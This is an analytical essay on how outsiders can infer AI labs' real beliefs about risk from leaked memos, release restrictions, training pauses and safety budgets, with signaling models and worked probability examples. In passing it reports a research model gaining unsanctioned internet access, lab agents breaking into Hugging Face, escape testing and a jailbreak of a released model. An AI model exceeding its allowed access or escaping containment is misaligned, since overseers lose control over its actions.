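Staff write differently when they expect outsiders to read their words. Members of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee learned in 1993 that the public would see transcripts of their meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found in 2018 that less experienced members came better prepared afterwards but became more reluctant to challenge their colleagues. Employees of AI labs have now watched lawyers read their industry's emails aloud in court. Sutskever's 2023 memos included cellphone pictures of messages, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. He sent the final versions as disappearing messages, so the frankest records may be the least likely to survive.

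Employees also use memos to compete for money and attention. A safety team that wants more staff has a reason to describe a test result as frightening, while a product team that wants to meet a launch date has a reason to call it routine. Crawford and Sobel's model applies to both teams, with the company's leaders in the regulator's place. An outsider who obtained only the safety team's memo might conclude that the company was more afraid than it admitted, and one who obtained only the product team's memo might conclude that the company's public warnings were insincere.

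Even sincere internal statements can seem to conflict because they answer different questions. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how that estimate could be right even if overall progress has sped up far less. Models improve through better methods as well as more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times. As the easy discoveries run out, the necessary speed-up rises to perhaps ten. A reporter with a leaked copy of the polls would therefore have been wrong to accuse Anthropic of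 hiding a twelvefold acceleration in overall progress.

Also, no single document shows what "the lab" believes. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about them. An executive who asked ten of those researchers for a number in August would probably have heard several different ones, and could have quoted one just below 2 or one above it without misrepresenting the researcher who gave it.

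## Release decisions as evidence of belief

A company's staff can keep disagreeing about how dangerous a model is, but the company eventually has to decide who may use it. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people want or believe from their choices instead of their words. Release decisions are attractive evidence because a company may lose sales by holding a model back, whereas issuing a warning costs it nothing.

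However, release decisions depend on more than beliefs about risk. Suppose a lab thinks that releasing a model would lead to a disastrous attack with probability q, and counts the attack as a loss of L, which includes lawsuits, damage to its reputation and its concern for the victims. If it expects to earn R from the release, it holds the model back when qL is greater than R. Suppose two labs both put q at 2 percent and L at $20 billion, so both expect a loss of $400 million. A lab that would earn $1 billion releases its model, and a lab that would earn $100 million doesn't. An outsider who saw only the decisions would wrongly conclude that the second lab was more worried about an attack.

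### Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to make the model generally available, and said that a wider release of such capable models would have to wait for safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, as would more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

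Two weeks later, Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed Mythos on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. He called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing," according to BitcoinWorld's *Sam Altman Blasts Anthropic’s Mythos Model as Deceptive ‘Fear-Based Marketing’*, which dates his appearance to April 21. On April 30, Altman announced in a post, reproduced by Neowin, that OpenAI would start giving a new model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders."

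OpenAI had been restricting similar models for months, so this was not the quick change of mind it looks like. The company began a trial of vetted access in February, before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On April 14, a week before the podcast in which Altman mocked Anthropic's restrictions, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that only vetted security firms, organizations and researchers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer hacking requests.

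The two companies also restricted different things. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and limited only a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic at first kept its whole model from the public. In April, Axios wrongly reported that OpenAI was limiting its next main model, and later corrected the story. The table includes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited in June at the government's request.

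| Model | Who got access | What the public could use | Who chose the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 7) | About 50 organizations, with about 150 more invited in June | Older Claude models, until June 9 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April 14) | Vetted security firms, organizations and researchers | GPT-5.4 with safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (April 30) | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5 with safeguards | OpenAI |
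| GPT-5.6 (June) | About 20 organizations | Older models at first | The US government |

Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that vetted users of GPT-5.5-Cyber could hunt for bugs, study malware and write code to prove that a flaw was real, but that OpenAI still blocked them from using it to steal passwords or write malware.

Altman could sincerely have believed that vetting the users of a model with weak safeguards was sensible, while withholding a model from everyone else was melodramatic. OpenAI had written on April 14 that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," and it planned to admit thousands of individuals to its program. He also had a commercial reason to belittle Mythos, because he was about to sell a competitor to it.

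### What outside testers found

Anthropic's decision is easier to explain by fear because Mythos did unusually well when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated company had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

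GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios. A difference of one success means very little, because two identical models that each succeeded a quarter of the time would get different totals in about four out of five such comparisons. If OpenAI's own tests had also shown rough equality by April 21, Altman had some reason to think that Anthropic was dramatizing abilities that the public would soon be able to buy.

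Better evidence came in June, when *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 sets of hacking tests. It roughly estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13), compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5 (range 1 to 5). Epoch explained that some earlier comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The version that Anthropic's partners received also finished a second British simulation, involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

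Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic's free credits had also paid for far more searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

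Stanislav Fort, who runs the security firm Aisle, told Axios in April that limiting a model's release makes "more sense" if the worry is that it can write new exploits, because existing models could already find bugs. Mythos made its clearest advance in writing exploits, so Anthropic had a real danger to worry about. That doesn't establish that Anthropic limited the release because of this worry.

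### What OpenAI's restriction shows

OpenAI's decision to vet users of GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests that it took the danger of AI hacking seriously, but a company that cared only about its own interests might have done the same.

OpenAI had already applied the same policy to the weaker GPT-5.4-Cyber, so new evidence isn't needed to explain the decision, though it might have learned something between April 21 and April 30, for example from its final tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also expanded the program a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and may have wanted to offer security companies something comparable. Imitation can explain only part of the decision, however, because the trial began in February.

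Government pressure is another possibility. Altman promised in his post to work with the government on access, and the White House was discussing new rules for releasing models. Liability alone would probably have been enough. A company that deliberately weakens a model's safeguards and sells it to anyone who asks would have a poor defense in court if a criminal used it to shut down a hospital.

If worried leaders would restrict such a model with probability 0.95, and unworried leaders facing all these pressures would do so with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1.19. That raises a 50 percent estimate that OpenAI's leaders were worried to only 54 percent. The decision is stronger evidence against the narrower claim that they thought AI hacking was pure hype. If they had thought so, they would have expected neither lawsuits nor government anger, and would have had little reason to turn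 customers away.

OpenAI's actions would be better evidence of its beliefs if the outside pressure eased. A company that had restricted access only to please the government or match a rival should then relax its rules, while a worried one should keep them. So far the pressure has mostly grown. In August, OpenAI expanded its program but still reserved its most permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for a stricter tier, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That model responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5 percent for the ordinary version and 2 percent for the version in the lower tier. OpenAI has therefore kept a consistent policy for several generations of models, but the policy has not yet been tested without the pressure.

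### Why Anthropic might have held Mythos back

Anthropic may have restricted Mythos because it feared the consequences of a wider release. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or wanted to sell exclusivity. A fourth possible reason, based on Altman's accusation, is publicity. These explanations lead to different predictions about prices, when access would widen, and how much revenue Anthropic gave up.

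Anthropic does seem to have been short of computing power. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the company had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply revenue by about 80 in a year. He denied having bought too little computing power by any reasonable standard, but acknowledged that getting more could take "a month or two."

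If scarce computing power had been Anthropic's only problem, it could have sold Mythos to anyone willing to pay a high enough price. Instead, it gave away up to $100 million of use, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at list price. Scarcity alone is unlikely to explain that choice. But the credits cost Anthropic less to provide than their list price, and they can turn some of the world's largest technology companies into regular customers.

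The later prices are evidence against the exclusivity theory. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that both use the same underlying model. Fortune (2026) reports that both cost $10 per million input tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview. A company selling exclusivity would have charged approved users more. Still, Anthropic might have profited from exclusivity in other ways, such as through closer relationships with its cloud-company partners, which also sell its models.

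Access widened quickly. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and said that a general release would require "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 one week later, which is awkward timing for the company.

A charitable explanation is that Anthropic in effect released the model to the public without most of its hacking ability. Anthropic had written that the hard part was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to block defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately imprecise. They passed requests that seemed risky, including some harmless ones, to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. But Anthropic must have been preparing Fable 5 when it published the June 2 announcement, and readers of that announcement would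 not have guessed that a public version was a week away.

The other explanations fit the timing too. Anthropic had filed confidentially on June 1 for its share offering, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, and a popular new product would help it find buyers for the shares. It was also giving subscribers a 50 percent higher weekly limit on its programming tool, which suggests that computing power had become less scarce. Limiting the model to a chosen few for nine weeks before a public launch is also what one would expect from a publicity campaign.

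The revenue Anthropic gave up is hard to measure. Amodei said in the interview that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, but he benefits if people believe it. Computing power was also short. If Anthropic was already selling nearly all it had, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of its other models, and the revenue it gave up (R in the earlier formula) may have been small. In that case, even a slight worry would have justified waiting. The best evidence would be internal forecasts from March comparing revenue from a wide release with revenue from a limited one, and showing how much spare computing power the company expected to have.

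### Restrictions that help the lab

Some of Anthropic's restrictions lost it customers, while others mainly affected its competitors. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes a safeguard in Fable 5 that would have secretly made the model worse at helping people develop advanced language models. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack its safeguards, and estimated that the change would affect about 0.03 percent of use. After complaints, it agreed to pass such requests to an older model and tell users when it did so.

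A lab that feared a race to build dangerous AI would want this safeguard, but so would a lab that merely disliked competition. Blocking hacking requests is better evidence of concern, because it also blocks security companies that pay the lab and mostly benefits people who have no dealings with it.

Stratechery asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. It answers that the company believes what it says about safety and also believes that it is the right company to manage the danger, so each decision that helps the business also seems justified on safety grounds. This is close to self-persuasion. If Stratechery's explanation is correct, no release decision that benefits Anthropic could show whether sincere belief or self-interest motivated it.

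### When the government makes the choice

In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like." *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organizations got access at first.

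OpenAI's tighter limits on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5-Cyber are almost no evidence that the company had become more worried. Nearly any company would have agreed to the government's request for them. The government's ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had just forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment if it refused. Worried and unworried companies would both have complied, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

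What OpenAI would have done without the request is better evidence of what it believed. Altman told employees that limited access was "not our preferred long term model." In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed in broad access and planned a general release within weeks. It had also rated GPT-5.6 below "critical," the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI apparently thought its safeguards were good enough for a general release, although it may also have objected to limited access because the delay cost it money or because it disliked letting officials choose its customers.

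Anthropic also resisted the government's attempt to restrict Fable 5. The government was reportedly worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other available models could find them without a jailbreak. A company can consistently believe that a model is dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them, although critics saw hypocrisy in Anthropic warning about its own model and then fighting the restriction. Anthropic also had a large financial interest in believing that the safeguards made the model acceptable.

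The government's choices are also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. While Anthropic's models were under export controls, the government did not visibly object when OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports that the updated model scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Epoch considers that test too easy to separate the best models. Axios also cites reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration contributed to the crackdown.

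### Would a frightened lab build AI at all?

Critics who judge AI labs' beliefs by their conduct most often argue that lab leaders would stop building the technology if they really feared a catastrophe. Whether to stop is a much larger decision than whether to release a particular model.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The center's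 newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, signed the statement, so the signers probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with safety-focused labs at the frontier than with developers who care less about safety. In a passage quoted by the forum user kouteiheika, the company calls this position "a calculated bet." Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic's actions reduce the chance of civilizational collapse more than they increase it. He also described a "race to the top," in which a successful and careful company shames or inspires its rivals into behaving better.

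OpenAI's leaders give another reason to keep building more powerful models. According to Fortune (2026), both companies hope these models will work out how to make later ones safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made this argument while also favoring binding rules that would slow every company.

A lab that fears a catastrophe could still decide to build. Suppose it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if it leads the field and 15 percent if a less careful rival does. If it stops, the rival will lead. If it builds, it has an even chance of leading, which reduces the overall risk by its own estimate from 15 percent to 12.5 percent.

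Risk if it builds: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 15% = 12.5%

Risk if it stops: 15%

The lab will build unless its participation raises the danger of the race by more than 2.5 percentage points, for instance by pushing the rival to hurry. A lab that sees almost no risk will also build, because building is profitable. Suppose that 90 percent of labs with frightened leaders and 99 percent of labs with unworried leaders would continue. An observer who starts with a 50 percent estimate that a lab's leaders are frightened should lower it to 48 percent if the lab continues and raise it to 91 percent if the lab stops.

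Anthropic's decision to build AI is therefore weak evidence that its fears are insincere. The example doesn't show that building is right, because that depends on numbers the lab has an incentive to misjudge. The most important is its own safety advantage. If the risk under its leadership would be 14 percent instead of 10, building lowers the overall risk by only half a percentage point, and a small increase in racing would cancel that benefit. Founders could easily overrate their own lab's safety, much as the student debaters overrated the side they had to defend.

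The example also assumes that the alternative leader is careless. Amodei said in the same interview that he trusts some competitors, and he singled out Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. If a rival as careful as the lab led in half the cases where the lab didn't, the risk would be 12.5 percent if the lab stopped and 11.25 percent if it built, which halves the benefit of building. A race to the top would increase that benefit. If the lab's example made the careless rival in the original case safer, reducing the risk under that rival's leadership from 15 to 13 percent, the risk from building would be 11.5 percent, and racing would have to add more than 3.5 points for building to be a mistake.

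Two labs can each make this calculation while treating the other as the careless rival. If racing adds two percentage points to the risk, each lab expects a risk of 14.5 percent if it builds and 15 percent if it stops. Both therefore build, although both would prefer an enforceable agreement that removed the two points. The Next Web sums up this charitable reading of the labs' conduct as building fast, warning loudly and hoping that regulation arrives in time. It also offers a harsher reading, that the warnings are "reputational insurance" in case something goes wrong. Under either reading, labs would keep building while calling for regulation.

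Decisions about speed reveal more about a lab's beliefs than the decision to build. In the original example, a slower schedule that reduced the lab's chance of leading from 50 to 45 percent would raise the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, from 12.5 to 12.75 percent. A frightened lab should therefore accept the delay if the extra time lowers the risk by even slightly more than that, while an unworried lab would see no reason to. A lab that claims to build only because its rivals are careless should be especially willing to slow down when it has a comfortable lead. Amodei said in June that Anthropic was "very far ahead" in the quality of its models.

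### OpenAI's pauses

In one example of a delay, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes what the company changed before and after resuming. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test whether they could get out, and uses a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

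The pause is better evidence of belief than a decision to keep building, because it meant giving up something a lab would value whether or not it was worried. Economists call an action a *costly signal* when it shows belief or intent because an insincere actor would lose more than it gained by taking it. How well the pause fits that definition depends on how much the lab gave up.

The pause lasted at most 12 days. Suppose OpenAI was spending $50 million a day on the computing power involved. A 12-day pause would have cost $600 million if all that computing power stood idle, or $150 million if three quarters of it could do other work, such as answering customers' questions or training smaller models. OpenAI also ran some risk of falling behind, but 12 days is short compared with the leads of several months that Epoch estimated for the best hacking models. The new rules may hinder OpenAI more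 than the pause did, because training without live internet access will restrict researchers for as long as the policy lasts.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to a global catastrophe. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face that summer, and a second break-in could have led to lawsuits, a government order or trouble with its planned share offering. Any company that found a flaw in its own security would want to fix it. Altman had also endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace eight days before the pause began, so continuing as normal would have been embarrassing.

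If frightened leaders would have paused after such an incident with probability 0.8, and unworried leaders with probability 0.4, the pause has a likelihood ratio of 2. If we had put the probability that the leaders are frightened at 50 percent, the pause would raise it to 67 percent. Pausing without an incident, or for several months while a rival caught up, would have been much stronger evidence of fear, because an unworried company would hardly ever do either.

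OpenAI had made two similar decisions in August. It announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also delayed its next main model, Astra, after tests showed the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. The delay is consistent with its treatment of GPT-5.6, which it had rated below that level and wanted to release widely. A company that follows its own thresholds whether they favor delay or release is easier to believe than one that is cautious only when caution is popular, although OpenAI sets the thresholds and runs most of the tests itself.

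OpenAI seems to have kept its position despite these delays. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra behind only Anthropic's best model. But OpenAI's leaders had to decide before they knew how the delays would turn out, so the loss that matters for judging their beliefs is the one they expected at the time.

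## Hiring, spending and binding commitments

A lab's pauses last a few days and usually follow an accident, but it pays for safety staff and computing power every month, even when nobody is asking about safety. This makes budgets and long-term promises appealing evidence of what its leaders believe. They are good evidence only if a lab that was pretending to care would not have made the same commitments.

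### When only a sincere lab would pay

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using university degrees as his example. If able people find a degree much easier to earn than others do, employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful.

Suppose an AI lab gains 10 in sales, recruits and goodwill from regulators if it is believed about safety, and a program of safety work costs 12. A sincere lab values the extra safety itself at 6, so the program's net cost to it is 6. An insincere lab places no value on the safety, so its net cost is 12.

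Sincere lab: 10 − 6 = 4, so it pays.

Insincere lab: 10 − 12 = −2, so it doesn't.

An observer who sees the program can therefore conclude that the lab is sincere. Now suppose that the work also improves the product and brings in 4. The cost falls to 2 for the sincere lab and to 8 for the insincere lab, which now gains 2 by running the program. Both labs therefore fund it, and the observer can no longer use it to tell whether a lab is sincere. Something like this has already happened. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, partly as safety research, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

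A sincere lab can still set itself apart by doing more safety work. If costs and benefits grew in proportion, a program 1.5 times as large would again cost the insincere lab 12, but would cost the sincere lab only 3. Spending is therefore informative only beyond the point where safety work pays for itself.

The result also depends on how much a good reputation is worth. If an approaching share sale raised the value of being believed from 10 to 15, the insincere lab would pay for the original program too. Competition can discourage even a sincere lab from paying. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) points out that a lab can send cheap signals without changing its behavior much, while expensive ones may stop it from competing successfully. If a close race raised the sincere lab's cost from 6 to 11, neither lab would pay, and an observer would be wrong to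 conclude that both were insincere.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of threats between countries, Quek (2020) sorted costly signals into four kinds by when the sender incurs a loss and whether that loss depends on the sender keeping its word. In 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the same four kinds to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*. The last column of the table draws on that report's examples.

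| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building large facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Years of accounting for the chips in its data centers |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it gets some of the value back if it keeps its word | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

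Quek's examples of reducible costs include a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters do little to win a war, but they make war less damaging for that government and so make its threat to fight more believable. Likewise, a lab that has paid for research into how its models work will find it easier to keep a promise not to release models it doesn't understand.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war over territory and had incurred, or would incur, a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For three of the kinds, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2. If people judge labs the same way, small sacrifices will rarely persuade anyone unless they also make a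 promise easier to keep. But the experiment measured only how believable people found the threats, and their judgments could be wrong.

*Decoding Intentions* also compared OpenAI with Anthropic in 2022 and 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a long account of the model's dangers and its own efforts to reduce them. *Decoding Intentions* judged that this had done little to convince people that OpenAI was cautious, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among its competitors. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its first Claude model until another company released something similar. The paper classed this delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic would keep losing business it could not recover.

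Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper's criticism of OpenAI, was on the company's board at the time. Altman complained to her that the comparison would damage OpenAI. The board, including Toner, fired him weeks later, and she left the board after he returned.

The delay is weaker evidence than its eventual cost suggests. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic's leaders could hardly have known how much they were giving up. The company was also small and had little computing power to serve the public. In any case, Anthropic now releases new models about as often as its rivals do.

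### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new "Superalignment" team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the 20 percent it had pledged. When US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, Altman answered that the company was committed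 to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company."

The first promise covered research on controlling future superhuman AI. The second could also cover filters that block harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would need anyway to sell the product.

Even the original promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI was growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that the company had computing power equal to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If "secured to date" meant the 2023 figure, the promised 20 percent was 20,600 chips, or about 5 percent of what OpenAI had in 2024 and 1.2 percent of what it had in 2025. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20 percent over four years, the team was due about 5,150 chips at a time, or 0.3 percent of the 2025 total. These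 shares would be larger if OpenAI also counted chips it had ordered but not yet received.

In Quek's terms, the pledge was an installment cost that the sender can stop incurring. He argues that such a signal may need something else to tie the sender's hands. OpenAI's pledge had no such constraint. It specified neither a number of chips nor a schedule, and no outsider could check whether the team had received its share.

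The broken pledge shows how OpenAI's leaders ranked the research once it competed with the product, but it doesn't show that the company was insincere in 2023. Sutskever, who helped make the promise, plainly cared about the problem, and Altman may have meant it too until hundreds of millions of customers wanted the same chips. A useful question about a similar promise from any lab today is what would happen if the lab didn't keep it.

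### Current figures on safety work

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research by AI agents used about 12 percent. The safety estimate is the most direct figure published for a leading lab.

The figure leaves out the computing power that Anthropic uses to serve customers, so safety's share of the total must be lower. A single week can also be unusual, for instance if the lab is in the middle of a large training run. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on a slower pace, and that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

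Even 6 percent of a large lab's research budget can be a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2025 by Epoch's account, the research budget would have been nearly $5 billion. Safety's 6 percent would have been about $300 million in three months. A smaller lab could devote half its computing power to safety and still do much less safety work.

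How a lab defines safety work matters as much as the percentage it reports. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that would still work if companies relabeled their projects to get around it. They start from the simplest rule, counting everything an AI company does as making AI more capable, and then allow narrow exceptions for safety research and some product work. They would rather misclassify some harmless safety work than let a company present capabilities research as safety. A lab reporting its own safety share has the opposite incentive. Training a model to follow instructions reliably could count as either safety or capabilities work, and a lab that reclassified it as safety might double its safety figure.

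Staff numbers are less precise. Olson (March 2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count excluded staff who handled more ordinary problems, such as abusive content or privacy. A lab that included them could truthfully report a far larger team.

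Epoch now keeps a daily archive of job postings by Anthropic and OpenAI. The archive could show whether either company starts recruiting more safety researchers after a frightening result, although a company can advertise a job without filling it.

Published research is easier to count. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* collected the titles of the labs' publications in January 2026 and used an AI model to judge how likely each was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind's safety share directly with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. DeepMind's list includes ordinary academic papers, whereas the other two choose what to feature on their websites, so DeepMind's share is probably closer to how its researchers spend their time. Labs also keep much of their capabilities research secret for commercial reasons. If a lab does 90 capabilities projects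 and 10 safety projects, but publishes only 10 of the capabilities projects and all of the safety projects, half of its publications will be about safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades what companies do in several areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it too has a position to defend. Its reviewers ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks because it runs a broader set of tests and works with various outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The ranking suggests that how much a lab's leaders talk about safety is a poor guide to how much the lab does about it. xAI's Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, while Meta's best-known scientist spent years mocking such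 warnings.

### Why low spending is hard to interpret

A lab might spend little on safety because its leaders aren't worried. They might also be worried but know of no project that would help, or care little about harm that falls on other people. A simple rule shows how these reasons combine. A lab that weighs costs against benefits will fund a safety project if

p × r × H × w > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, r is the fraction of that probability the project would remove, H is the total harm, w is the weight the lab gives to that harm, and C is the project's cost. A lab that cared only about its own losses would have a low w, because most of the victims of a catastrophe would be neither its shareholders nor its staff.

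Suppose that a project costs $100 million and that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm.

| Lab | Probability of catastrophe | Fraction removed | Weight on the harm | Value of the project to the lab | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 100% | $200 million | Funds it |
| B | 10% | 1% | 5% | $50 million | Declines |
| C | 10% | 0.05% | 100% | $50 million | Declines |

Labs B and C are five times as worried as lab A, but only A spends anything on the project. Lab B spends nothing because it mostly ignores harm to others, and lab C because it thinks the project would hardly work. Judging the labs' beliefs by their budgets would therefore wrongly suggest that A is the most worried.

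Changes in a lab's safety spending can reveal more about its leaders' beliefs than the amount it spends. If a lab doubled its safety budget soon after a frightening result, its leaders would more likely have changed their beliefs than become more generous. But the result might also have suggested useful new projects, or alarmed customers whom the lab wanted to reassure.

Spending on computing power is much clearer evidence of what labs believe about a different question, how fast AI will progress. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of it, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) review of the company's prospectus. The total includes about $161 billion in five-year leases of Google's chips through Broadcom and about $115 billion with Google Cloud. At the end of June the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, less than a sixth of what it has promised to spend.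 Few people would sign such contracts unless they expected AI to become far more valuable, so the contracts are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their own forecasts of rapid progress. They don't show whether the leaders expect that progress to be dangerous.

The contracts also raise the financial cost of slowing down. Unless Anthropic can cancel or resell the capacity, it will owe the money whether or not it slows down. It could use the chips to serve customers during a pause in training, but those customers might leave for rivals with newer models. The company has therefore committed itself, in Quek's sense of tying hands, much more firmly to growth than to restraint.

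### Promises and the cost of breaking them

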